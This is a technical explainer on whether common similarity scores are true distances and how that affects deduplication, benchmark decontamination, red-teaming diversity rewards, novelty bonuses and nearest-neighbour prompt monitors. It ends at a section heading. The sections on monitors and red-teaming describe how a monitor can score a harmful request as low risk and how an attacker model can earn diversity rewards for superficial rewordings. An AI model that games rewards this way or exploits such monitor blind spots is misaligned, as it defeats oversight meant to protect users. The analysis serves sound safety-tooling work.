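# When similarity scores that are not true distances undermine AI safety tools

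## How similarity scores are used in AI safety tools

A similarity measure gives each pair of items a number that is higher when the items are more alike. Engineers who build AI systems use these numbers when they have more text than anyone can read. The numbers help them find repeated passages in training data, keep test questions out of that data, direct automated attackers towards new attacks, guide exploring agents towards unfamiliar situations, and flag suspicious requests to a model in use. All five tasks bear on safety, and each requires a program to decide whether two things are "close".

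Several of the most common similarity measures do not meet the strict mathematical definition of distance. People disagree about how much this matters, but documented failures of AI safety tools offer a way to find out.

### Comparing texts by their words

The simplest measures count the n-grams that two texts share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a word or a piece of one. A program collects n-grams by sliding a window of length n along the text one step at a time and recording each distinct run once. For example, "The cat sat on the mat" has four three-word runs, or trigrams: "the cat sat", "cat sat on", "sat on the" and "on the mat". "The cat sat on the rug" shares the first three, but its last is "on the rug".

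Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct n-grams two texts share, divided by the number found in either. If A and B are the two sets of n-grams, it equals |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The cat sentences share three trigrams out of five distinct ones, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Containment is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other, |A ∩ B| / |A|. Three of the first sentence's four trigrams occur in the second, so its containment in the second is 0.75.

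Containment depends on the direction of comparison. The two directions give the same score for the cat sentences only because each sentence has four trigrams. The longer sentence "yesterday the cat sat on the mat and slept" has seven trigrams, including all four from the first cat sentence. Containment of the short sentence in the long one is therefore 1, while containment of the long sentence in the short one is 4/7, or about 0.57. Containment is the natural choice for finding a short passage inside a long document because Jaccard similarity falls as the surrounding document grows, even when the passage appears word for word.

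Broder defined both quantities in 1997 in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, while looking for near-copies among more than 30 million web pages. He also pointed out that small and large values of n each have a drawback. With n set to one word, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are identical. With a large n, small edits lower the score sharply, because changing one word alters up to n different n-grams. Replacing "mat" with "rug" at the end of the cat sentence altered one trigram. Replacing "sat" with "slept" in the middle alters three, and Jaccard similarity falls to 1/7, about 0.14. A paraphrase such as "a feline rested upon the rug" shares no trigram with the original and scores zero.

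A collection of billions of documents has too many pairs to compare them all, so engineers use MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from short fingerprints and also goes back to Broder's paper. It gives every possible n-gram a random rank. When the n-grams of two texts are combined, each is equally likely to rank lowest, so the chance that the lowest-ranked one occurs in both texts is exactly their Jaccard similarity, which is three in five for the cat sentences. A program can therefore keep only a small sample of the lowest-ranked n-grams from each document and estimate the similarity of any pair by counting matches in the samples. Broder thought 100 sampled n-grams per document reasonable and 200 more than enough.

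### Comparing texts by embeddings

An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that related texts get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths.

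For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and the products of their matching coordinates add up to 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The angle between them, called the angular distance, is about 16 degrees. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because they point the same way, even though the second is twice as long. Many tools use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, or 0.04 for the first pair.

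Embedding models are appealing because a good one can place "a feline rested upon the rug" near "the cat sat on the mat", even though the two share no three-word phrase. However, which texts count as near depends on what the model learned in training, and no one can check that by counting phrases.

### What counts as a true distance

A metric, or true distance, must satisfy three axioms. The distance between two items is zero only if they are identical. The distance is also the same in both directions, unlike driving time through a town of one-way streets. Finally, under the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For example, a flight from Oslo to Rome through Paris never covers fewer kilometres than the direct route.

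The triangle inequality is the axiom that lets an engineer bound the distance between two items without comparing them directly. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be very far apart.

Similarity rises as distance falls, so people usually apply the metric axioms to one minus the similarity. One minus Jaccard similarity is a metric on sets of n-grams, as Broder stated. Containment is not symmetric, because the containment of A in B can differ from that of B in A. Cosine distance can break the triangle inequality, though the angle between the vectors does not, as Cook shows in *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality*.

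### Five tools that depend on closeness

Deduplication removes repeated text from training data. A program compares documents, treats any pair above a chosen similarity threshold as near-duplicates, and drops the surplus copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes a method that uses MinHash over 5-grams to find matches, then confirms each one with a score based on the edits that separate the two texts. A typical threshold is a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, as in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026). Missed duplicates matter because a language model is more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in its training data, including private details, and an attacker can sometimes extract what it has memorised. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found that such attacks succeed mainly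 because of duplicated sequences, and that retraining models on deduplicated data cut the risk substantially.

Decontamination applies the same comparison to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for measuring a model. The program compares each question with the training data and removes the documents that match. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, searched for shared runs of eight tokens, gave rare phrases more weight than common ones, and deleted documents that scored 0.85 or higher. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Jaccard comparison over runs of seven characters, with a threshold of 0.95 between two training items and a looser 0.80 when one of the pair comes from a test. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) used embeddings and removed every document with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a benchmark prompt or answer. If test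 questions remain in the training data, the model's score partly measures memorization, and its developer may credit it with a skill or a safeguard that it lacks.

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find prompts that make it misbehave. In automated red-teaming, a second model writes the attacks and earns a reward for each success, which can lead it to repeat one attack that works. A diversity reward gives it a bonus for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) measures this difference by n-gram overlap and by cosine similarity between embeddings, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses the same two measures to penalize attacks that resemble earlier successful ones. If a superficial rewording counts as a new attack, the attacking model can keep earning rewards for variations on one attack while other weaknesses go undiscovered.

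An agent that learns by trial and error, in a game or a simulation for instance, may earn a similar reward, called a novelty bonus, when its current situation is unlike those it has already seen. This comparison often uses embeddings of the agent's observations. The agent wastes exploration on trivial changes that the score rates as novel. When the score rates important changes as familiar, the agent leaves parts of the environment unvisited, and its developers never learn how it would have behaved there.

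Nearest-neighbour monitors work on a model already in use, judging each new item by the stored items closest to it. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) introduced one that screens prompts without fine-tuning. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a version that stores 50 prompts the model should accept and 50 it should reject. This version finds the 13 stored prompts with the smallest cosine distance to a new prompt and takes a weighted vote in which closer prompts count for more. If all 13 were equally far away and nine came from the rejected set, the risk score would be 9/13, or about 0.69. The monitor runs this vote on ordinary sentence embeddings and on the language model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads), then combines the results. A harmful request whose neighbours are mostly harmless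 gets a low score, so the monitor fails to stop the misuse.

### Why the errors go unnoticed

A bad similarity score can go unnoticed because the tool keeps running and its output looks much as it would with a good score. In decontamination, the *K2-Horizon* developers list 197,149 matches in 88,625 removed documents, and they logged every deleted line, so anyone with the log can check whether a deletion was right. There is no comparable record of documents that should have matched but did not. The developers warn that their search will not find paraphrased or translated test questions.

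A tool can miss a pair of documents that its similarity measure would have caught, because it never compares them. To save time, large-scale tools usually sort MinHash fingerprints into buckets and compare only documents that share a bucket, a technique called locality-sensitive hashing. Reflection then computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair, which removes false matches but cannot recover a pair that never shared a bucket. How often this happens depends on the settings. *Nemotron-CC-Math* reports that in its deduplication, a pair with Jaccard similarity S shares at least one bucket with probability 1 − (1 − S¹³)²⁰. That probability is 99.7% at a similarity of 0.9 but about 68% at 0.8, the target threshold, so roughly a third of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8 are never compared.

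Testing the tool on known cases shows only whether it detects cases of that kind. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which presents a collection of research-level mathematics problems, reports a search for runs of 14 and of 18 words shared between the collection and any evaluation question. The search found none. To check that it worked, the developers planted 71 problems copied verbatim from the collection, and the search recovered all 71 with a containment of 1. This is good evidence against verbatim copying but no evidence about paraphrases or translations, which, as the developers acknowledge, this kind of search does not detect. A reader who sees only "zero overlap" can easily assume that it rules out paraphrases and translations too.

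Errors in similarity scores are hard to notice in both monitors and rewards, but for different reasons. A nearest-neighbour monitor always finds 13 neighbours, because some stored prompts must be the closest even if none is close, and their vote always produces a number between 0 and 1. With a diversity reward or a novelty bonus, a faulty score can look like progress, because training pushes the model toward the kinds of change that the score overrates, and both the reward and the measured diversity rise.

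Finding what a check misses usually takes a second method that doesn't share its weakness. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same substance as a test item but different wording. They ranked training items by cosine similarity to each test item, then had a language model judge a sample of the closest pairs, since high cosine similarity alone did not show that two problems were the same. Computing the embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end processors, and the search required open access to the training data. Most outsiders don't have that access, and a developer whose standard check found nothing has little reason to pay for a second search.

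There are three competing explanations for these failures. The first is that the tools rely on inferences that only a true distance supports, so a score that breaks the distance axioms leads them to group, rank or reward the wrong items. The second is that good similarity scores never needed to satisfy the axioms, and the failures come from how people use the scores, such as where they set a threshold or what they average. The third is that the score measures the wrong thing, such as wording or topic when the task depends on substance or intent, so a true distance would fail too.

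## Which similarity measures are true distances, and what that guarantees

The strongest argument that broken axioms cause the failures is that tools rely on the triangle inequality to draw conclusions about pairs they never compare. When a measure breaks the inequality, those conclusions can be wrong, and the program can silently skip a match. *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) calls the inequality "an absolute requirement for algorithmic correctness and efficiency". On this view, engineers should choose measures that obey it, especially since switching to one often takes almost no extra work.

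### Ruling out many items with one comparison

Suppose a search index has sorted its stored items into groups. For each group it keeps one representative, z, and the distance R from z to the group's farthest member. When a query q arrives, the program first computes d(q, z), the distance from the query to the representative. By the triangle inequality, d(q, z) is at most d(q, y) + d(y, z) for every member y. Rearranging gives a lower limit on the distance from the query to any member:

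d(q, y) ≥ d(q, z) − d(y, z) ≥ d(q, z) − R

If the query is 10 units from z and R is 3, every member of the group is at least 7 units from the query. A search for items within 5 units can therefore skip the whole group after one comparison, however large the group is.

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) lists about ten well-known index designs that work this way, including the ball tree, the cover tree and the M-tree. Schubert warns that these indexes can miss results when a measure breaks the triangle inequality, though some applications can tolerate that. The inequality also speeds up k-means, a common method for sorting items into a fixed number of groups, by letting the program skip distance calculations that can't change the outcome. More recently, *TRIM* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to speed up searches through high-dimensional vectors such as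 embeddings.

Grouping also depends on the triangle inequality. Suppose a deduplication program picks one document as a representative and groups with it every document whose Jaccard similarity to it is at least 0.8. Each member is at a Jaccard distance of at most 0.2 from the representative, so any two members are at most 0.4 apart and have a similarity of at least 0.6. This minimum can't be raised, because some pairs reach it. If the representative has ten n-grams, one member may lack two of them and another may lack a different two. Each has a similarity of 8/10 to the representative, but only 6/10 to the other. The minimum holds even for pairs the program never compared, but it falls with every further link in a chain.

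### Eight measures and the three axioms

For two texts with n-gram sets A and B, the Dice coefficient is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), or twice the number of shared n-grams divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. The overlap coefficient is |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), or the number of shared n-grams divided by the size of the smaller set. The raw inner product of two embeddings is the cosine formula without the division by the vectors' lengths.

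BLEU, a score from machine translation research that some diversity rewards use, compares a candidate text with a reference text. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the candidate's runs of consecutive words that occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

The table below applies the axioms to one minus each similarity, except for angular distance, where it uses the angle itself. The last column gives an example where two steps add up to less than the direct distance.

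| Measure | Zero only between identical items? | Same in both directions? | Obeys the triangle inequality? | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance | Yes, for n-gram sets | Yes | Yes | None |
| Dice distance | Yes, for n-gram sets | Yes | No | 1/3 + 1/3 < 1 |
| One minus overlap coefficient | No | Yes | No | 0 + 0 < 1 |
| One minus containment | No | No | No | 0 + 1/2 < 1 |
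| One minus BLEU | No | No | No | 0.33 + 0.33 < 1 |
| Cosine distance | Yes, for directions | Yes | No | 0.1 + 0.1 < 0.38 |
| Angular distance | Yes, for directions | Yes | Yes | None |
| One minus raw inner product | No | Yes | No | −1 + −1 < 1 |

Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002) shows that three sets are enough to break the triangle inequality for Dice and overlap. Take {1}, {1, 2} and {2}, where each number stands for an n-gram. The Dice coefficient of {1} and {1, 2} is 2/3, so their Dice distance is 1/3, and the same holds for {1, 2} and {2}. The distance from {1} to {2} through {1, 2} is therefore 2/3, but the direct distance is 1 because the two sets share nothing. Jaccard distance satisfies the inequality on the same sets, because each step is 1/2 and they add up to exactly the direct distance of 1.

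The overlap coefficient does worse. Both {1} and {2} lie inside {1, 2}, so each has an overlap of 1 with it and a distance of 0. For example, {1, 2} might be a long document that contains a chemistry question and an unrelated history question. Each question overlaps perfectly with the document but not at all with the other question. A program that assumed these were true distances would treat the two questions as identical.

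Containment fails in a similar way even when the program measures it in the correct direction. Suppose a document has 10,000 n-grams, 20 of which make up a test question, and a copy of the document lacks only those 20. The question's containment in the document is 1, and the document's containment in the copy is 0.998, but the question's containment in the copy is 0. Subtracting each score from 1 to get a distance, the two steps add up to 0.002, while the direct distance is 1. Containment is still useful for finding leaked questions, but a program must compare each question with each document directly instead of inferring one score from others.

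Defining distance as 1 − BLEU can break the triangle inequality on short sentences that differ by a word or two. Take "the cat sat quietly today", "a cat sat quietly today" and "a cat sat quietly yesterday". The first and second sentences share four of five words, three of four two-word runs, two of three three-word runs and one of two four-word runs. Their BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of those shares, about 0.67. The second and third sentences also score 0.67. The first and third have no four-word run in common, so their score is zero. The distance from the first sentence to the third is therefore 1, but the distances from first to second and second to third add up to only about 0.66. Versions of BLEU that smooth away the zeros would give different numbers.

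*Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) points out that an item may not be its own closest match when similarity is measured by the raw inner product. For example, the vector (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with itself but 2 with (2, 0). Scaling every embedding to length 1 first removes this problem, because the inner product then equals the cosine similarity.

Tools compare representations of texts, so even a measure with a "yes" in the table's first column of answers can give two different texts a distance of zero. "Ha ha ha" and "ha ha ha ha" contain the same single trigram, so the Jaccard distance between their trigram sets is zero. Any distance on embeddings can also be zero between different texts, because a model can assign both the same list of numbers. This always happens when the model cuts off long inputs at a fixed length and the texts differ only after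 the cut. A measure that allows zero distance between different items but meets the other axioms is a pseudometric. It supports all the skipping and grouping described above, but it can't distinguish texts that have the same representation.

### Where Jaccard sits among the n-gram measures

Jaccard, Dice and containment are all versions of one formula, the Tversky index:

S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

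Here A \ B is the set of n-grams in A but not in B, and the weights α and β set how much the n-grams only in A and only in B, respectively, lower the score. The formula gives Jaccard similarity when both weights are 1, the Dice coefficient when both are 1/2, and the containment of A in B when α is 1 and β is 0.

Kjos-Hanssen (2021) proved in *Interpolating between the Jaccard distance and an analogue of the normalized information distance* that one minus the Tversky index is a true distance exactly when α and β are equal and at least 1. Jaccard distance is the case where both equal 1, and any smaller weight on the unshared n-grams breaks the triangle inequality. The result follows from a more general theorem, which Kjos-Hanssen verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

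Counting some n-grams more heavily than others preserves the triangle inequality. Many tools give rare n-grams more weight because a shared rare phrase is better evidence of copying than a shared common one like "in the middle of". Bădică and Bădică describe an earlier proof by Kosub that still holds when the size of a set is the sum of its members' weights instead of their number. If some n-grams have a weight of zero, the result is a pseudometric, because sets that differ only in those n-grams are at distance zero.

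### Cosine distance and the angle

Texts A and C can each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to text B but only 0.62 to each other. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 25.8 degrees. If B's arrow lies midway between those of A and C, then A and C are about 51.7 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.62. The cosine distances from A to B and from B to C are 0.1 each, which add up to 0.2, but the distance from A to C is 0.38. The triangle inequality fails because, for small angles, cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so doubling the angle nearly quadruples the distance.

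The angles themselves do obey the inequality, and Schubert uses this to find the lowest cosine similarity that two links allow. Call the angle between x and z a, the angle between z and y b, and the angle between x and y c. The direct angle can't exceed the sum of the other two, so c ≤ a + b. Cosine falls as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so cos c ≥ cos(a + b). (If a and b add up to more than 180 degrees, the largest possible c is 360 degrees minus their sum, which has the same cosine, so the limit still holds.) The standard formula for the cosine of a sum gives

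cos c ≥ cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

The sine of an angle between 0 and 180 degrees is the square root of one minus its squared cosine. Substituting this leaves a limit that uses only similarities:

sim(x, y) ≥ sim(x, z) · sim(z, y) − √[(1 − sim(x, z)²)(1 − sim(z, y)²)]

With both links at 0.9, this is 0.81 − 0.19, or 0.62 again. The limit is tight, because three arrows in the same plane can reach it. It weakens quickly as the links' similarities fall. If both links are at 0.71, or about 45 degrees each, the end texts can be at right angles, with a similarity of zero. If both are at 0.5, the end texts' similarity can be as low as −0.5.

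For search, the more useful limit is the highest similarity a member of a group could have to the query. The same steps, starting from c ≥ a − b, give the same formula with a plus sign in front of the square root:

sim(x, y) ≤ sim(x, z) · sim(z, y) + √[(1 − sim(x, z)²)(1 − sim(z, y)²)]

Suppose every member of a group has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the group's representative, and the query's similarity to the representative is 0.3. Then no member's similarity to the query can exceed 0.27 + 0.42, or about 0.69. A program searching for items with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the query can skip the group.

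Suppose a query is at a cosine distance of 0.7 from a group's representative, and every member of the group is within 0.1 of that representative. An engineer who treated cosine distance as a true distance would conclude that every member is at least 0.6 from the query, and so has a similarity of at most 0.4. A search for items with a similarity of at least 0.5 would then skip the group, even though it could contain an item with a similarity of 0.69. If the stored items were known attacks and the query was a new prompt, the skipped item could be the one that would have triggered an alarm.

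The correct limit takes very little time to compute. In Schubert's timing tests, converting each similarity to an angle and back took about 610 nanoseconds with Java's built-in functions and 59 with a faster library. Computing the limit with a square root instead took 9.7 nanoseconds, compared with 8.2 for reading two numbers and adding them. Schubert timed only the formulas, not a complete search index, so the results give little indication of how many groups a real index would skip.

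Engineers can also replace cosine similarity with the angle. Each cosine between −1 and 1 corresponds to exactly one angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and a higher cosine always means a smaller angle. Sorting by angle therefore gives the same order as sorting by cosine, and a cosine threshold of 0.9 selects the same items as an angle threshold of about 25.8 degrees. A search that compares the query with every stored item returns the same neighbours either way. The switch can change the result when a program adds or averages the numbers, or uses them as weights in a vote.

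A second repair is to scale both arrows to length 1 and take the straight-line distance between their tips. This is a true distance, equal to the square root of twice the cosine distance, so it ranks items in the same order. Geraci and Pellegrini (2007), in *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval*, relied on this relationship when they clustered up to 100,000 bibliographic records and searched only the clusters whose representatives were closest to the query. Their method found more of the true neighbours in less time than two earlier ones, but it can miss some. The angle gives a tighter lower limit on similarities that haven't been measured. If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the angle guarantees a similarity of at least 0.62 between A and C, while the straight-line distance guarantees only 0.60.

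### Which measures have an exact hash

MinHash, the fingerprinting method behind most large-scale deduplication, offers another reason to prefer true distances. It is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, in which a program gives each item a short value, called a hash, so that similar items often receive the same one. Charikar studied the exact form, where the program picks a hash function h at random and, for every pair of items,

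Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = sim(x, y)

For some similarity measures, there is a hashing scheme in which the chance that two items get the same hash equals their similarity. Charikar proved that a measure can have such a scheme only if one minus the measure obeys the triangle inequality.

To see why, let the distance between two items under any one hash function h be 0 if their hashes match and 1 if they differ. This distance could break the triangle inequality only if x matched y and y matched z but x didn't match z, which is impossible because h(x) = h(y) and h(y) = h(z) imply h(x) = h(z). The inequality holds for every hash function, so it also holds for the average distance over all of them. The average distance between x and y is the probability that their hashes differ, which is 1 − sim(x, y).

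MinHash, which sets h(x) to the lowest-ranked n-gram in x, is an exact hash for Jaccard similarity, so Charikar's theorem proves in one step that Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality. Earlier proofs took more work. In 1971, for example, Levandowsky and Winter split the Venn diagram of three sets into its seven regions and compared their sizes. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (2016) adds two short proofs that use no hashing.

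The theorem rules out an exact hash for Dice and overlap because both violate the triangle inequality on the sets {1}, {1, 2} and {2}. It also rules one out for cosine similarity, but Charikar gives an exact hash for a related measure based on the angle between two vectors. The hash records which side of a random plane through the origin each vector is on. The plane separates two vectors θ degrees apart with probability θ/180, so their hashes match with probability 1 − θ/180. For vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9, this probability is about 0.86.

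An exact hash lets engineers calculate how many pairs a tool will miss. *Nemotron-CC-Math* gives the chance of sharing a bucket as 1 − (1 − S¹³)²⁰, which works because S is both the Jaccard similarity and the chance that one hash matches. Liu's *Estimating Similarity* (2002) gives the same kind of formula for angles. With 13 hashes per bucket and 20 buckets, a pair of embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would share a bucket about 94% of the time.

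Putting a different similarity into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an engineer uses these MinHash settings but defines near-duplicates by a Dice coefficient of 0.8. If the engineer enters 0.8 into the formula, it predicts that the program will compare 68% of the pairs at that threshold. But a Dice coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of only 0.67, where the program compares about 10% of pairs. Converting the threshold to Jaccard similarity first avoids the mistake, so this is a calibration error, even though it involves a measure that isn't a true distance.

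Obeying the triangle inequality doesn't guarantee an exact hash. The Braun–Blanquet similarity is the number of shared items divided by the size of the larger set. One minus this similarity is a true distance, but Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues proved in *On the Distortion of Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2019) that the similarity has no exact hash.

A measure without an exact hash can still have a useful inexact one. Many searches only need more similar pairs to be more likely to match, as *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) notes about Charikar's result. MinHash meets this looser standard for Dice, and random planes meet it for cosine. The raw inner product can't meet it if the program uses the same hash function for stored items and queries. An item matches itself with probability 1, but another item may have a higher inner product with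 it and would then need to match with a probability above 1.

### Approximating the measures that have no exact hash

Chierichetti and colleagues asked how closely a similarity measure with an exact hash can approximate a measure that has none. They define the distortion of a measure S as the smallest number δ for which some measure S′ with an exact hash stays between S/δ and S for every pair. A distortion of 1 means that S has an exact hash. If the distortion is 2, the best approximation gives at least one pair only half the similarity that S does.

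The distortion approaches 2 for both Dice and Braun–Blanquet as the number of possible items grows. For Dice, MinHash stays within a factor of 2 because Jaccard similarity is never less than half the Dice coefficient. The overlap coefficient's distortion equals the number of possible items. For cosine similarity between n-dimensional vectors with no negative entries, the distortion is between √n and 6√n.

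No hash can match every pair of texts with a probability equal to their overlap. Suppose a document consists of 100 n-grams, and each of 100 short texts contains a different one of them. The short texts have zero overlap with each other, so a hash that reproduces this must always give them different values. The document's hash value can then match at most one of theirs at a time, so its 100 match probabilities add up to at most 1. At least one short text must therefore match the document with a probability of 1% or less, although its overlap with the document is 1.

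A similar example gives the lower limit on distortion for cosine similarity. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, take one arrow along each axis and another that points equally along all of them. The last arrow has a cosine similarity of 1/32 to each of the others, but an exact hash can give it an average similarity of at most 1/1,024 to them, so the distortion is at least 32. But the similarities in this example are tiny, so it doesn't show a large error near a threshold such as 0.9.

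Chierichetti and colleagues also measured the ratio of Dice to Jaccard on real text. They drew 50 million random pairs of documents from each of three collections, two of scientific papers and one of Wikipedia articles, and treated each document as a set of words. The ratio averaged between 1.70 and 1.81. The ratio of Braun–Blanquet to Jaccard was closer to 1, averaging between 1.29 and 1.45. The Dice ratio should be lower for near-duplicates, because it equals 2/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. It is close to 2 for nearly unrelated documents, which make up most random pairs, but only 1.11 when J is 0.8.

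### How large the violations can be

Distortion describes how hard a measure is to hash, and it can be large even when the triangle inequality fails only mildly. The size of that failure is the smallest factor ρ for which the direct distance is never more than ρ times the sum of the two steps. A true distance has a ρ of 1. For the Tversky index, Kjos-Hanssen cites a formula by Gragera and Suppakitpaisarn:

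ρ = ½(1 + √(1/(αβ)))

Jaccard's weights of 1 give a ρ of 1, and Dice's weights of 1/2 give a ρ of 1.5. The three tiny sets reach Dice's limit exactly, because their direct distance of 1 is 1.5 times the sum of the steps, 2/3. Containment has a β of 0, so the formula gives no finite ρ. The document with the missing test question also shows that the ratio has no limit, since its direct distance was 500 times the sum of the steps and a longer document would make the ratio larger.

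For cosine distance, ρ is 2. If the two steps are p and q, the direct distance is at most (√p + √q)², because the square root of cosine distance obeys the triangle inequality. That is never more than 2(p + q), because the difference is (√p − √q)², which can't be negative. Two links with cosine similarity 0.9 can come close to this limit, with a direct distance 1.9 times the sum of the steps. The factor of 2 holds in any number of dimensions, so an engineer can use it to allow for the violation, or remove the violation by switching to the angle.

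An engineer can restore the triangle inequality just as simply for Dice, by dividing the Dice coefficient D by 2 − D, which converts it to Jaccard similarity, J. This follows from D = 2J/(1 + J), a relationship that Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023) use in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, a paper on medical images. Dice rises whenever Jaccard rises, so the two measures rank pairs in the same order.

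No such conversion works for the overlap coefficient. Each question is at distance 0 from the document that contains it, so no multiple of the sum of those two distances can reach the distance of 1 between the questions. Rescaling doesn't help either. The coefficient gives a question and its document the same score as two identical items, so any new scale that puts identical items at distance 0 must also put each question at distance 0 from the document. The triangle inequality would then require the distance between the two questions to be 0 as well. The only remedy is to use a different measure, which will rank some pairs differently.

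The more a measure violates the triangle inequality, the weaker the guarantee. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Semi-metric Spaces* (2015) shows this for programs that choose a set of items that are both good and far apart, such as a varied page of search results. With a true distance, known algorithms always find a set that scores at least half as well as the best possible one. When the triangle inequality holds only up to a factor ρ, the guaranteed share falls to 1/(2ρ), which is one third for Dice distance and one quarter for cosine distance. These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better. The overlap coefficient has no finite ρ, so it gets no such guarantee.

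## The case that good similarity scores need not be distances

Long before engineers applied the distance axioms to language models, psychologists found that people's judgements of similarity often violate them. A score that obeys the axioms may therefore be a poor match for what people mean by "similar", and a system built to enforce them may make more mistakes. People who take this view accept that a search index loses some guarantees when its score isn't a true distance, but they think a better score matters more than those guarantees.

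### How people judge similarity

Most theories of similarity in the 1970s represented objects as points in a space, with less similar objects farther apart. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky compared each axiom of distance with how people behave.

If similarity is the reverse of distance, all objects must be equally similar to themselves, because an object's distance to itself is always zero. But when people judge whether two identical items match, they answer correctly more often for some items than for others. In some recognition experiments, people even mistake an item for a particular other item more often than they identify it correctly. If the chance of confusing two things measures their similarity, that item is more similar to something else than to itself.

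Tversky's main evidence concerned symmetry. He chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and asked 69 Israeli students whether they preferred "A is similar to B" or "B is similar to A" for each pair. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first.

This could have been just a habit of speech, so two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20. One group rated how similar North Korea was to China, for instance, and the other how similar China was to North Korea. *Studies of Similarity*, by Tversky and Gati, lists average ratings of about 14.2 for the first question and 13.1 for the second. Across all pairs, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first. That difference is statistically reliable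 but small, and some pairs showed the opposite pattern. Japan's similarity to the Philippines averaged 12.4, against about 11.9 for the reverse.

Asymmetry also appears in tasks that don't ask for similarity ratings. In another of Tversky's experiments, 32 people saw two block letters flash briefly on a noisy screen and said whether they were the same. They knew one of the letters in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the known letter contained all the strokes of the other, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the known letter was the simpler one. Tversky still thought symmetry held in many settings and was a useful approximation in many others. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) introduces an index of how consistent a set of judgements is with symmetry.

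Tversky offered only an example against the triangle inequality, adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He thought theories of similarity should not take the inequality for granted, though he did not think the example refuted it.

### Choosing which differences count

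Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of points in a space. The Tversky index comes from one version of this idea, the ratio model. The index for texts counts n-grams, while the ratio model measures how prominent each set of features is. If every feature is equally prominent, this is equivalent to counting them. As before, α weights the features found only in the first object, and β weights those found only in the second.

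Suppose a toy train has 10 features, a real train has 40, and they share 8. The toy then has 2 features of its own and the real train has 32. The table shows how the choice of weights changes the result.

| α | β | Resulting measure | Toy compared with real train | Real train compared with toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Jaccard similarity | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Dice coefficient | 0.32 | 0.32 |
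| 1 | 0 | Containment | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | An intermediate case | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which differences count. The toy scores so highly on containment because that measure leaves out the 32 features that only the real train has.

Tversky explains the asymmetry by proposing that people focus on the object they are asked about, so α is larger than β. The toy's few unusual features then matter more than the real train's many extra ones. If people weight the two objects differently, no version of the ratio model that fits their judgments can be a true distance, because Kjos-Hanssen's theorem requires equal weights.

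Subtracting a similarity score from 1 to get a distance assumes that difference is the opposite of similarity. Tversky and Gati tested this assumption with 20 sets of four countries, each made up of a well-known pair and a less familiar pair. One group of 30 students chose the more similar pair in each set, and another group of 30 chose the more different pair. If the two judgements were exact opposites, the percentages choosing the well-known pair in each group would add up to 100, but the sum averaged 113.5. For example, about 67% found West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, yet 70% found them more different. Familiar countries have many known features, both shared and distinct, and the students seem to have given shared features more weight when judging similarity. However, when students rated 21 pairs of countries on both similarity and difference, the ratings were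 close to opposites, with a correlation of −0.98.

### Testing the triangle inequality on people

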